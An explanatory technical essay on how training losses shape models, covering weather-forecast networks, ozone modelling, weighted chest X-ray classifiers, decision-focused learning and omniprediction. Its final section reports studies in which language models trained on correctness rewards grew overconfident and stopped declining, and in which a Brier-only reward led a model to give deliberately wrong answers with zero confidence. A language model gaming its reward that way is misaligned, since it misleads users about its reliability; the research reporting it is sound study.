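At a correlation of 0.6, the realistic forecast still scores 0.80, but the one with 40% too little amplitude now scores 0.96. The score is lowest at $\sigma=1$ whatever the correlation.

They continued training the published GraphCast with the new loss but left the weights for variables and levels unchanged. This took about 26 days of computing on one graphics processor, compared with about a year to train a model of this size from scratch.

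They report that the model's effective resolution, roughly the finest scale at which its forecasts are realistic, went from 1,250 km to 160 km. The improvement is large, but the two figures rest on different criteria, so their ratio is not an exact measure of it. The original model's five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of their energy at wavelengths of 1,250 km. The retrained model never blurs in this way, and 160 km is where its longer forecasts start to contain too much energy.

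In forecasts for the summer of 2022, the original GraphCast made tropical cyclones too weak, especially at longer lead times. The retrained model made them about as strong as they were in ECMWF's analysis, which is itself slightly too weak, and located them as well as the original did. It also produced more realistic extremes of surface wind. Temperature extremes were already realistic, probably because ground elevation strongly influences temperature and the model is given the exact elevation.

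### What the sharper forecasts cost

By the formula, at a given correlation $\rho$, a forecast with realistic amplitude has a root mean squared error $\sqrt{2/(1+\rho)}$ times the lowest possible. The error is 3% higher at a correlation of 0.9 and 12% higher at 0.6. The long, predictable waves contain most of the variation in many fields, so the overall increase in error should be small at first and grow with lead time.

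Subich and colleagues combined nine forecasts, started 12 hours apart, into an improvised ensemble and found little change in the error of its mean. They did not report the error of single forecasts. Averaging nine forecasts blurs them again, so this test hides much of any increase in the error of a single forecast.

The ensemble's CRPS improved for most variables, but part of the gain came from the additional training. Subich and colleagues checked this by giving GraphCast the same extra training with ordinary squared error and with absolute error. The table shows the CRPS five days ahead (lower is better).

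| Model | Geopotential, 500 hPa | Temperature, 850 hPa | Humidity, 700 hPa | East-west wind, 850 hPa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GraphCast | 84.3 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 1.340 |
| Extra training, squared error | 82.1 | 0.664 | 0.526 | 1.335 |
| Extra training, absolute error | 80.6 | 0.654 | 0.499 | 1.313 |
| Extra training, corrected loss | 80.5 | 0.653 | 0.510 | 1.341 |

More than half of the improvement in geopotential and temperature came from ordinary extra training. Training on absolute error worked about as well as the corrected loss for these two variables and better for humidity and wind. But only the corrected loss kept the fine detail, so it improves realism more than the CRPS score. Short-range precipitation forecasts got worse. Rain is patchy and never negative, so waves describe it badly.

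When Dunstan and colleagues added a stage of training with Subich's loss to FastNet, the root mean squared error of single forecasts rose by "only a few percent". FastNet's grid spacing is about 100 km, and the error might rise more in a finer model, which has more unpredictable detail to preserve.

The new loss also upset the balance between variables, giving too much weight to humidity and north-south wind and too little to temperature and geopotential. Dunstan and colleagues had to add another set of weights to correct this. Anyone who changes the loss but keeps the old weights may change how much each variable counts without noticing.

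#### Wind speed and direction

Squared error weakens forecast winds for a similar reason. Models usually predict wind as an east-west and a north-south component. If the true wind is 10 m/s and the forecast direction is off by an angle $\theta$, the squared error summed over both components for a forecast speed $s$ is $s^2+100-20s\cos\theta$, which is lowest at $s=10\cos\theta$. When the direction is 30 degrees off, a forecast speed of about 8.7 m/s therefore gives the lowest error.

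Dunstan and colleagues replaced the two wind components in the loss with speed and direction, and gave speed five times the weight of direction. Forecast speeds became less biased. Direction forecasts improved in light winds but got worse in strong ones, which they attributed to the heavier weight on speed.

They also tried adding the horizontal slopes of each field to the loss. This removed a honeycomb pattern that the network's internal mesh had left in the forecasts, but it raised the ordinary error. A final model combined all three changes and kept their benefits, with nearly the same error as a model trained on squared error alone. The trade-off between accuracy and realism therefore seems milder than the separate experiments suggest, at least at this resolution.

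### Detail in ensemble forecasts

An ensemble can represent uncertainty about a storm's position without blurring the storm. In the example with two squares, half the members can put a full storm in the first square, and the other half can put it in the second. Because the CRPS rewards the right probabilities, training on it does not push the model to blend the two outcomes. Accordingly, members of the AIFS-CRPS ensemble show no visible blurring even ten days ahead.

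Training with the CRPS loss can add false detail instead of removing real detail, because the loss scores each grid point separately and does not measure whether neighbouring values fit together. In early tests, Lang and colleagues found that smooth fields such as geopotential gained spurious small-scale variation as the forecast went on, which made the contour lines wiggly. They reduced this by removing fine detail from the previous state before adding the network's predicted change to it.

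*A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025) then changed the loss by splitting each field into a smoothed version and the remaining fine detail, scoring each part with a near-CRPS, and adding the two scores with equal weight. A small simulation with sine waves shows why this helps. When the waves' position is random, the point-by-point score is the same for forecasts of any wavelength, because wavelength doesn't change the range of values at each grid point. A loss split into three scales, however, is lowest at the correct wavelength.

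In the weather model, the new loss brought the amount of small-scale variation closer to that in the reference data, mainly by removing excess variation. The effect was largest for geopotential, though a mismatch remained at the smallest scales. Over daily forecasts for 2019, the CRPS was almost the same with both losses, so the added realism does not seem to have reduced forecast skill. However, Lang and colleagues computed the scores on a coarser 1.5-degree grid, which may hide differences in the finest detail.

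The trade-off between realistic detail and low error thus arises partly from asking for a single forecast. One map cannot be both the mean of the possible outcomes and a typical example of them. An ensemble's members can serve as typical examples, and users who want the mean can average them.

### Ozone forecasts that improved only on average

The average of a set of forecasts can improve while the individual forecasts get worse. In *Atmospheric Chemistry-Climate Modeling with an AI Foundation Model*, Weber and Kelp (2026) adapted Aurora, a Microsoft weather model, to imitate a simulation of atmospheric chemistry. The simulation's ozone levels are biased, so they added a loss term that compared the model's ozone with satellite measurements between 250 and 20 hPa. They also trained a control model in the same way but without this term.

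On years outside the training data, the error in zonal-mean ozone (the average around each circle of latitude) fell by 23.4%, from 0.37 to 0.28 parts per million (ppm). But across 29 million individual measurements, the root mean squared error rose by 9.6%, from 0.43 to 0.47 ppm.

A new model can have a smaller error than the control in the average over a latitude but a larger error at individual places, because errors of opposite sign cancel in an average. Suppose the control model is 0.4 ppm too high at two places on the same latitude. Its average is also 0.4 ppm too high, and its root mean squared error is 0.4 ppm. If the new model is 0.6 ppm too high at one place and 0.4 ppm too low at the other, its average is only 0.1 ppm too high, but its root mean squared error is 0.51 ppm.

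The added term penalised absolute error at individual measurements, so the result that got worse was the one closer to the training target. Absolute error may still have improved, since a few large misses raise squared error more, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a term in the loss will improve its own target on new data. The satellite covered only about 1.3% of the map each day, so the model had little local information to learn from. Weber and Kelp recommend the method for studies of average ozone, but not for forecasts at particular places and times.

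The results also varied with season and height. From June to August, the error fell by 32.0% for the zonal mean and by 14.4% for individual measurements. From September to November, the zonal-mean error fell by 18.5%, but the error for individual measurements rose by 24.7%. Between 70 and 20 hPa, where ozone is plentiful, the zonal-mean error fell by 19% to 28%, but it rose by 9.5% at 100 hPa and by 20% at 200 hPa.

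Weber and Kelp link the pattern with height to the scaling of the new term. In the main loss, they divided each error by the typical daily change at its own level, but in the ozone term they divided every error by the same 5 ppm. A 10% error therefore counts ten times as much where ozone is 5 ppm as where it is 0.5 ppm, even though every level nominally has the same weight. The neglected levels were at the bottom of the range, rather than at the top as in AIFS, and their errors are small in absolute terms, at most 0.20 ppm. Confirming the cause would require a run with a separate scale for each level.

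## Training on the weighted loss or applying the weights afterwards

The extra ozone term did not reliably improve the forecasts it targeted, and classifiers can have a similar problem when developers give one class more weight. Suppose missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. Developers can multiply the loss on every pneumonia case by 99 during training. Or they can train on the ordinary loss, so that the model estimates true probabilities, and apply the weight afterwards by flagging every patient whose estimated chance of pneumonia is above 1%.

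Training on the weighted loss and applying the weights afterwards lead to the same decisions if the model is perfect. When it isn't, many developers expect training on the weighted loss to work better. For example, *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) states that a training objective that matches the evaluation metric "should improve performance".

### Chest X-rays and everyday images

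*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in two applications. The first used a 121-layer neural network and 91,324 chest X-rays, each with a single label (one of up to 14 diseases, or no finding). The second used a vision transformer with 86 million parameters and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard sets of everyday images with 10 and 100 classes.

In each experiment they gave one class 99 times the weight of any other. They trained five models with the weights and five without, then adjusted the unweighted models' probabilities with the same formula that turned a 10% chance of a gale into 50%. With a weight of 99, the formula turns a 1% chance of pneumonia into 50%.

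They judged all the models on the weighted loss, the objective of weighted training. They also measured "classification utility", which gives a correct answer on the chosen class 99 times the credit of any other correct answer. The table shows averages over the five runs. Lower loss and higher utility are better.

| Class with extra weight | Loss, trained with weights | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Utility, trained with weights | Utility, adjusted afterwards |
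|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting afterwards gave a lower weighted loss in every case, by 7.0% for pneumonia and 27.3% for cats. For every class except infiltration, the worst of the five adjusted models beat the best of the five trained on the weighted loss. The X-ray network also did 3.7% better with adjustment when the weights were the inverse of each class's frequency, a common remedy for rare classes.

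The gains in utility were smaller. Utility rose by 5.8% for pneumonia but did not change for cardiomegaly or infiltration, and it rose by only 0.1% for cats despite the 27.3% gain there. A decision changes only when a probability crosses a threshold, so better probabilities often leave decisions unchanged.

The adjustment is essential. When Autor and colleagues left the unweighted models' probabilities unadjusted, those models did much worse on pneumonia than the weighted ones.

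### Why the weights can weaken learning

A classifier has to learn how likely each class is for a given image and then turn that likelihood into an output. Autor and colleagues argue that weights produce the right output for a given likelihood but reduce the reward for learning the likelihood.

If one group of patients has a 30% chance of pneumonia and another has a 70% chance, the outputs that minimise the weighted loss with a weight of 99 are 97.7% and 99.6%. These are so close that telling the two groups apart barely reduces the loss.

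The size of this effect depends on the probabilities. Suppose a model gives everyone in a group the same probability, then learns to split the group into two halves with different probabilities. The table shows how much this lowers the expected log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class) if the model always gives the best output for the loss used. The weights are 1.98 for pneumonia and 0.02 for no pneumonia, which keeps their ratio at 99 to 1 and their average at 1.

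| Chance before the split | Chances after the split | Fall in ordinary loss | Fall in weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% and 70% | 0.0823 | 0.0034 |
| 10% | 5% and 15% | 0.0145 | 0.0029 |
| 1% | 0.5% and 1.5% | 0.0013 | 0.0014 |

At 50%, the weights cut the reward by a factor of about 25. At 1% they barely change it, and below that they increase it. Autor and colleagues therefore acknowledge that weighted training could work better where the first stages of learning are very easy.

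A doctor who acts on any chance above 1% will treat both the 30% patients and the 70% patients, so she gains nothing from a model that separates them. The weighted loss therefore appropriately gives that distinction little value. If weaker rewards do harm the model, they must do so through the training process. The image features that separate 30% patients from 70% patients probably also help to separate patients near 1%, and the weights remove much of the signal the network could use to learn those features. Multiplying all the weights by a constant would not restore that signal, because developers would have to reduce the step size to match.

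Noise is another possible cause. About 0.3% of the training X-rays, or roughly 190 images, show pneumonia, but they carry 23% of the total weight. An average with such uneven weights is about as noisy as an unweighted average over one-eighteenth of the images. Autor and colleagues reject a related statistical explanation because, if it were right, the unweighted model should also score better without any adjustment. This reason is unconvincing because unadjusted probabilities are fitted to a different loss and would score badly on the weighted one however well the model had learned. The experiments do not separate the two causes, and both may contribute.

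### How far the result extends

Autor and colleagues measured the loss on the test data throughout training and reported the best value from each run, so the reported losses are too low for both methods. This bias probably doesn't explain the pneumonia result, because the adjusted models were ahead after every pass through the data in every run. It could matter for infiltration, where the gap was only 1.4%.

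The comparison may also be slightly unfair to weighted training. Both methods used the same standard training settings, and a different learning rate might have suited the weighted loss better. Only the unweighted models' outputs received a correction. If the weighted models were poorly calibrated for their own loss, a simple correction might have removed part of the gap.

The result may also depend on the number of classes. Three of the four authors had earlier trained classifiers to detect only pneumonia, and found statistically significant but small effects in the same direction.

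Whether weights help can also depend on how easy the classes are to tell apart. *Thumb on the Scale* analyses networks in which developers keep the learned features and retrain only the last layer. Giving the rarer class more weight lowers the error on the worst-off class when the classes overlap moderately, but raises it when they are far apart. The paper compares this with an unweighted model without adjusted outputs, so it doesn't show whether weighting would beat adjusting the outputs when the classes overlap moderately.

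### When the model is wrong

Applying the weights afterwards works only if the probabilities are about right. Suppose an unweighted model gives a 0.2% chance of pneumonia to patients whose true chance is 2%. These patients should be above the 1% threshold, but the doctor would miss all of them. Training on the weighted loss might reduce such errors, because it gives more weight to the cases that affect the decision.

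Econometricians have studied this trade-off for simpler models. Hansen and Dumitrescu (2013), in *Parameter Estimation with Out-of-Sample Objective*, look for the single number $\theta$ that best forecasts future observations under the linex loss, which Claeskens and Hjort describe for floods. The loss again penalizes forecasts more for being too low than for being too high, and a constant $c$ controls how much more.

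A forecaster can choose the $\theta$ that minimises the average linex loss on past data. Or she can assume that the data follow a normal distribution, estimate the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and calculate

$$\theta = \mu + \frac{c\,\sigma^2}{2},$$

which is the best forecast if the assumption is true. With a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and $c=2$, the best forecast is 1.

The table shows the expected extra loss compared with the best possible $\theta$, summed over as many new observations as the sample contained.

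| Data | $c$ | Fitted to the target loss | Calculated from mean and variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Normal | 2 | 6.70 | 1.50 |
| Slightly non-normal | 1 | 0.83 | 7.86 |
| Slightly non-normal | 2 | 5.74 | 101 |

If the data are normal, estimating the mean and variance makes better use of the sample than fitting the target loss. The target loss grows exponentially, so a few extreme observations largely determine the fitted estimate. The advantage of using the mean and variance shrinks in small samples but does not vanish. With 100 observations and $c=2$, the extra loss is 2.7 from fitting the target loss and 1.5 from using the mean and variance.

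If the data are not normal, the formula gives the wrong answer. For $c=1$ it leads to a forecast of 0.500, when the best forecast is 0.496. These simulations used a million observations, so even this small bias was about three times the standard error. More data would reduce the noise in both estimates but not the bias. *How Should Parameter Estimation Be Tailored to the Objective?* (2022), the published version of the paper, treats this faulty conversion as a more serious problem than the loss of precision that a wrong model can also cause.

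The same choice comes up in forecasting several periods ahead. A forecaster can fit a model to two-month changes directly, or fit a one-month model and apply it twice. Hansen and Dumitrescu find that the more lopsided the loss, the more wrong the one-month model has to be before the direct method becomes competitive.

### Training on the cost of decisions

In operations research, the usual approach is to predict unknown quantities such as demand or travel times, then feed the predictions into a program that finds the cheapest plan. Decision-focused learning instead trains the prediction model on the cost of the resulting plan. The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) starts from the observation that more accurate predictions do not generally lead to better decisions.

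*Addressing Misspecification in Contextual Optimization* (Bennouna et al., 2024) gives a small example that can be presented as a choice between three roads with true costs of 1, 2 and 2. Only two prediction models are available.

| | Road 1 | Road 2 | Road 3 | Squared error | Road chosen | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True costs | 1 | 2 | 2 | | 1 | 1 |
| Model A | 10 | 1.1 | 1 | 83 | 3 | 2 |
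| Model B | 1 | 3 | 100 | 9,605 | 1 | 1 |

Model A is far more accurate but sends the driver down the wrong road. Model B's large error does no harm because it concerns a road that nobody should take. The two criteria conflict here because neither model is correct. A third model that made no errors would be best on both.

#### How wrong the model has to be

The earlier bread shop example can show when the switch is worthwhile. Suppose the shop's daily demand is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 loaves. The best order is then the mean plus 0.97 standard deviations, which is enough to meet demand on five days in six. If the owner estimates the mean and standard deviation from 30 days of sales and applies this formula, her order has a standard error of about 2.2 loaves. If she instead picks the order that would have cost the least over those 30 days, the standard error is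 about 2.7 loaves.

If demand is not quite normal, the formula gives a slightly wrong order even with unlimited data. With 30 days of sales, the formula remains the better method until this bias reaches about 1.6 loaves. With 300 days, the limit falls to about 0.5 loaves. The same formula can therefore be the better choice for a new shop but not for one with a long sales history.

*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for problems that include the shop's. It compares how often each method leads to large regret, meaning expected cost above the lowest possible. Fitting the model to the costs does better when the model family is sufficiently wrong, and fitting it by maximum likelihood does better when the family is exactly or nearly right. Earlier theory had considered only the limit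 of unlimited data, where any error in the model family makes fitting to the costs better. That was little help in practice because every model is somewhat wrong.

#### The training loss is often another proxy

Decision cost is hard to train on directly. A small change in the predicted travel times usually leaves the chosen road the same, so the slope of the cost is zero and gradient descent can't improve the model. When the choice does change, the cost jumps. Developers therefore often train on a smoother proxy for the decision cost.

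SPO+, a popular substitute for the true decision loss, leads to the best decisions if the model family contains the truth, but has no such guarantee otherwise. This is a problem because a wrong model is the main reason to train on decisions. Bennouna and colleagues propose a substitute that has the same minimisers as the true decision loss whether or not the family contains the truth. In their experiments, it beat both SPO+ and ordinary prediction when the family was reasonably far from the truth.

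Training from scratch on the decision loss can also fail to converge. *DFF* (2025) therefore starts with an ordinary prediction model and fine-tunes it on the decision loss. This keeps much of what the model learned from the ordinary loss, so it may also suit classifiers like those in the X-ray study.

### One predictor for many losses

So far the developers have known the costs of errors when they trained the model, but often they don't, or the costs differ between users. For example, someone's predicted probability of infection might inform both whether they may go for a walk and whether they may work in a nursing home, where a false negative is much worse. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, asked whether one model could serve all such users about as well as a separate model trained for each.

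An omnipredictor is a function $p$ that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome $y$ from inputs $x$ and satisfies

$$\mathbb E\big[\ell(k_\ell(p(x)),y)\big]\le \min_{h\in\mathcal H}\mathbb E\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]+\varepsilon$$

for every loss $\ell$ in some family. Here $\mathcal H$ is a reference class of models, such as all linear models with limited weights, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. The function $k_\ell$ takes the action that would be best for the loss $\ell$ if $p(x)$ were the true probability. It needs no further data. For squared error, $k_\ell$ returns the probability itself. For a missed case that costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, it flags everyone above 1%.

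The true probabilities would satisfy this condition for any loss and any reference class, but in general nobody can learn them exactly. The definition only requires that, for each loss, the adjusted predictor does almost as well as the best model in the reference class for that loss.

#### Why adjusting an ordinary model may not be enough

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an outcome whose true probability is $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$, where both inputs lie between 0.1 and 1. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best rule is to predict "yes" when the probability is above 50%, which means $x_2<x_1$. If a missed case is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 10%, and the rule becomes $x_2<9x_1$. The boundaries of the two rules are straight lines with different slopes.

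A developer who trains a linear classifier for equal costs gets a score based roughly on $x_1-x_2$. Changing the threshold on that score moves the line sideways but can't rotate it, and neither can recalibrating the score. An omnipredictor for linear models therefore cannot always be a linear model itself. In this case, training a simple model on the weighted loss also works better than adjusting it afterwards.

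#### The link to multicalibration

Gopalan and colleagues built their omnipredictors from multicalibration, an idea from fairness research. A multicalibrated model is calibrated within many overlapping groups as well as overall. Among patients given a 20% risk of having a disease, for example, about 20% of the men, 20% of the smokers and 20% of the over-60s should have it.

They extend the condition from groups to any function $h$ in the reference class. Among the cases that get the same prediction, $h(x)$ must be uncorrelated with the outcome. This condition is enough to give an omnipredictor for convex losses.

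A rival model $h$ may recommend different actions for different patients with a stated risk of 20%. Since $h$ is uncorrelated with the outcome in this group, its average action is the same for those who have the disease and those who don't. The loss is convex, so replacing all of $h$'s actions with that average cannot raise the expected loss. But $k_\ell$ already picks the best single action for a group in which 20% have the disease, so the expected loss of $h$ in this group cannot be lower than that of $k_\ell$. With approximate multicalibration, the same argument holds up to a small error.

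The argument needs convexity, and Gopalan and colleagues show that multicalibration alone may not be enough for losses that are not convex.

#### How much data it takes

Multicalibration is a demanding condition, so this approach needs a lot of data. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) showed that a weaker condition is enough. Ordinary calibration requires errors to average out at each predicted value, but the paper's version requires this only over all predictions on one side of any threshold. The remaining errors must also be uncorrelated with functions derived from the reference models.

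The proof uses a hypothetical world in which outcomes follow the model's probabilities. In that world $k_\ell$ is the best possible action, so the adjusted predictor's average loss is no higher than any reference model's. The two conditions ensure that each of these losses is about the same in the real world, so the adjusted predictor's average loss there is at most slightly higher than any reference model's.

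The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

| Task | Data needed for error $\varepsilon$ | Increase in data to halve $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising one loss | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 times |
| Multicalibration, best possible | $1/\varepsilon^3$ | 8 times |
| Omniprediction by a 2023 method | $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ | 1,024 times |
| Omniprediction by the 2025 method | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 times |

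Training one predictor to serve a whole family of losses, known as omniprediction, takes hardly more data than training for one loss. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) proved that multicalibration is strictly harder than omniprediction, so methods that achieve omniprediction through multicalibration must use more data than necessary.

A practical drawback of the 2025 method is that its predictor is random, so two patients with identical records could get different risks. Gibbs and Tibshirani avoided this for proper losses, and Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, did so in general at the same rate of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Fixing the random choices in advance works when no record occurs often, but it can ruin calibration when some records are common. Noarov and Roth therefore limit the random choices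 for each record to a range that narrows as the record appears more often in the data.

#### Subgroups and streams of forecasts

An intensive care doctor, a discharge planner and an actuary could use the same risk model with different losses and for different groups of patients. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to every combination of a loss and a subgroup from families listed in advance. The method needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases for a randomized predictor and $1/\varepsilon^3$ for a deterministic one, and Noarov and Roth later reduced the second figure to $1/\varepsilon^2$. The guarantee is looser for small groups. For a group that makes up 1% of patients, the permitted error is ten times as large as for the whole population.

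The results are less favourable when forecasts have to be made one at a time and past data may not resemble the future. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026) proves that no forecaster in this setting can match even two simple linear predictors on every bounded proper loss. For some sequence of outcomes and some such loss, the forecaster's expected average loss exceeds that of the better linear predictor by at least 1/12, however long the sequence runs. The difficulty comes from losses that jump at an arbitrary threshold. For a smaller family that includes squared error and log loss, the paper gives a method whose average excess loss goes to zero.

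#### What the guarantee leaves out

An omnipredictor's forecasts contain only the information it was trained to predict. That is enough for a yes-or-no outcome, because one probability describes the whole distribution, but it may not be enough for other outcomes. Gopalan and colleagues describe a quantity that is 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0.8 and 1. Its mean is 0.54 and its median is about 0.83. A quantity that always equals 0.54 has the same mean but a median of 0.54, so no adjustment can turn a forecast of the mean into a forecast of the median. The researchers handle such outcomes by predicting a distribution.

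The guarantee is also limited by the quality of the reference class, and it may be of little use for rare events. In the X-ray data, about 0.3% of patients have pneumonia. If a missed case has a loss of 1 and a false alarm has a loss of 1/99, a model that never flags anyone has an average loss of 0.003. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ must be well below 0.003 to be useful. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ is already a million, over ten times the number of X-rays that Autor and colleagues had.

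The theory also permits complicated predictors. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) studies how few linear scores an omnipredictor can use, a number the earlier results do not limit.

### Which approach suits which case

Applying the weights afterwards is the better default for a flexible classifier with plenty of data, especially if the weights may change or differ between users. A hospital that revises its 99-to-1 ratio can then move a threshold instead of retraining a network. Its developers need to check the probabilities near that threshold, since good calibration at 50% is little evidence of good calibration at 1%. This check takes many cases, because even among 10,000 patients with a true risk of 1%, the observed rate has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points.

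Training on the target loss is more attractive when the model is simple and known to be wrong, the loss is settled, and there is enough data for bias to matter more than noise. The eight-parameter wind models fit this description fairly well. Training them on the twCRPS improved their forecasts of strong winds but made their forecasts for ordinary days somewhat worse. Training on the target loss is also the natural choice when users need one specific quantity, such as a quantile, that they could not work out from a forecast of the mean.

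Many real cases fall in between, with a moderately flexible model and a moderate amount of data. Developers can then train one model each way, and perhaps train a third on the ordinary loss and then fine-tune it on the target loss. They should adjust and recalibrate every model's outputs, then compare the models by the target loss on validation data. They should not use the test data to choose the model or to decide when to stop training.

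## Rewarding language models for correct answers alone

The chest X-ray classifiers learned from a loss that depends on their predicted probabilities, but developers often train language models with a reward that doesn't depend on stated confidence. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program compares the answer with a reference solution. The reward is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then increases the probability of the kinds of output that earned more reward.

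Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If it has a 20% chance of getting a question right, guessing earns 0.2 on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing has the higher average reward at any chance above zero. If the model also has to state its confidence, its average reward is still 0.2 whether it states 20% or 99%.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained small language models with a reward for correct answers alone and with several alternatives. One task used a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions about short texts, in which some questions lacked the texts needed to answer them. Correctness-only training raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5, a 3-billion-parameter model, from 28% to 42%. Their figures imply that its average stated confidence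 also rose, from 81% to 97%. Qwen 3, a 4-billion-parameter model, declined to answer 13% of the questions before this training and 3% afterwards. On questions that lacked all the relevant texts, it declined 27% before and 6% afterwards.

The model stopped declining to answer because only correct answers earned a reward. Its stated confidence also rose, which the reward doesn't explain, since higher confidence earned no reward and no penalty.

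### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure of this kind of overconfidence is the expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by stated confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and calculates

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are correct and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average stated confidence. For example, suppose a model states 95% for 60 answers, of which 45 are correct, and 65% for 40 answers, of which 22 are correct. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.10, so the error is $0.6\times0.20+0.4\times0.10=0.16$.

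Calibration error can fall without a model's stated confidence reflecting its uncertainty any better. On the BigMath set of mathematics problems, correctness-only training cut Qwen 2.5's calibration error from 0.70 to 0.32 because accuracy rose from 25% to 67%, while average confidence rose from 95% to 99%. The stated confidence was still nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 53% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance.

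### Adding a penalty for wrong confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, from the correctness reward:

$$R = y-(q-y)^2,$$

where $q$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2 = 2pq-q^2 = p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

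The last term disappears when $q=p$, so the model earns the most, $p^2$ on average, by reporting its confidence honestly. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model should also give the answer most likely to be correct. At $p=0.2$, stating 20% confidence earns 0.04 on average, while stating 99% earns about −0.58.

Damani and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. They trained it on HotpotQA, again with some texts removed, and also tested it on six other sets of questions.

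| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training for correctness alone worsened calibration on the other tasks and barely changed accuracy. The combined reward roughly halved the calibration error on those tasks, but at 0.21 it was still large.

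The third row shows a form of post-processing, in which Damani and colleagues trained a second language model to predict whether the first one's answers were correct. This achieved most of the improvement in calibration error without changing the reward, but it requires running two models. On the other tasks, the model trained with the combined reward was clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

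The correctness-only model in this experiment did not state its confidence during training, which may account for some of the gap. Tan and colleagues had every model state its confidence during training and still found a large gap.

### Rewards that favour wrong answers

Tan and colleagues also tried rewarding the Brier score alone. If the model's stated confidence matches its probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is $-p(1-p)$, which is −0.25 when $p$ is 50%. But the model can get the maximum reward of 0 on every question by deliberately giving a nonsense answer with a stated confidence of zero.

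Adding a reward for correctness does not always prevent this. The table shows the expected reward for a model that tries its best and states its confidence honestly. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 in every column, so a negative number means that the model would get a higher expected reward by giving up than by trying.

| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Correctness and Brier | Brier alone | Correctness and log score |
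|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.09 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.57 |

The log score gives $\ln q$ for a correct answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. It is a proper scoring rule, but when combined with a correctness reward of 1, it makes giving up the better choice whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. Doubling the weight on the Brier score makes giving up the better choice below 50%.

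Each cell in the table gives Qwen 2.5's accuracy, then its calibration error, on the modified HotpotQA. Easy questions kept both relevant texts, medium ones lost one, and hard ones lost both.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7%, 0.365 | 42.5%, 0.550 | 21.0%, 0.737 | 42.0%, 0.551 |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2%, 0.042 | 41.8%, 0.090 | 20.3%, 0.145 | 41.7%, 0.064 |
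| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0%, 0.016 | 23.2%, 0.058 | 9.6%, 0.050 | 28.6%, 0.041 |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2%, 0.027 | 6.2%, 0.027 | 2.0%, 0.017 | 9.5%, 0.024 |
| Brier alone | 0.0%, 0.005 | 0.0%, 0.005 | 0.0%, 0.005 | 0.0%, 0.005 |

The combined reward kept nearly all the accuracy and removed most of the calibration error. Rewarding the Brier score alone produced a model that was almost perfectly calibrated but never answered correctly. Its remaining calibration error of 0.005 comes from the scale, which counts a stated confidence of 0 as about 0.5%.

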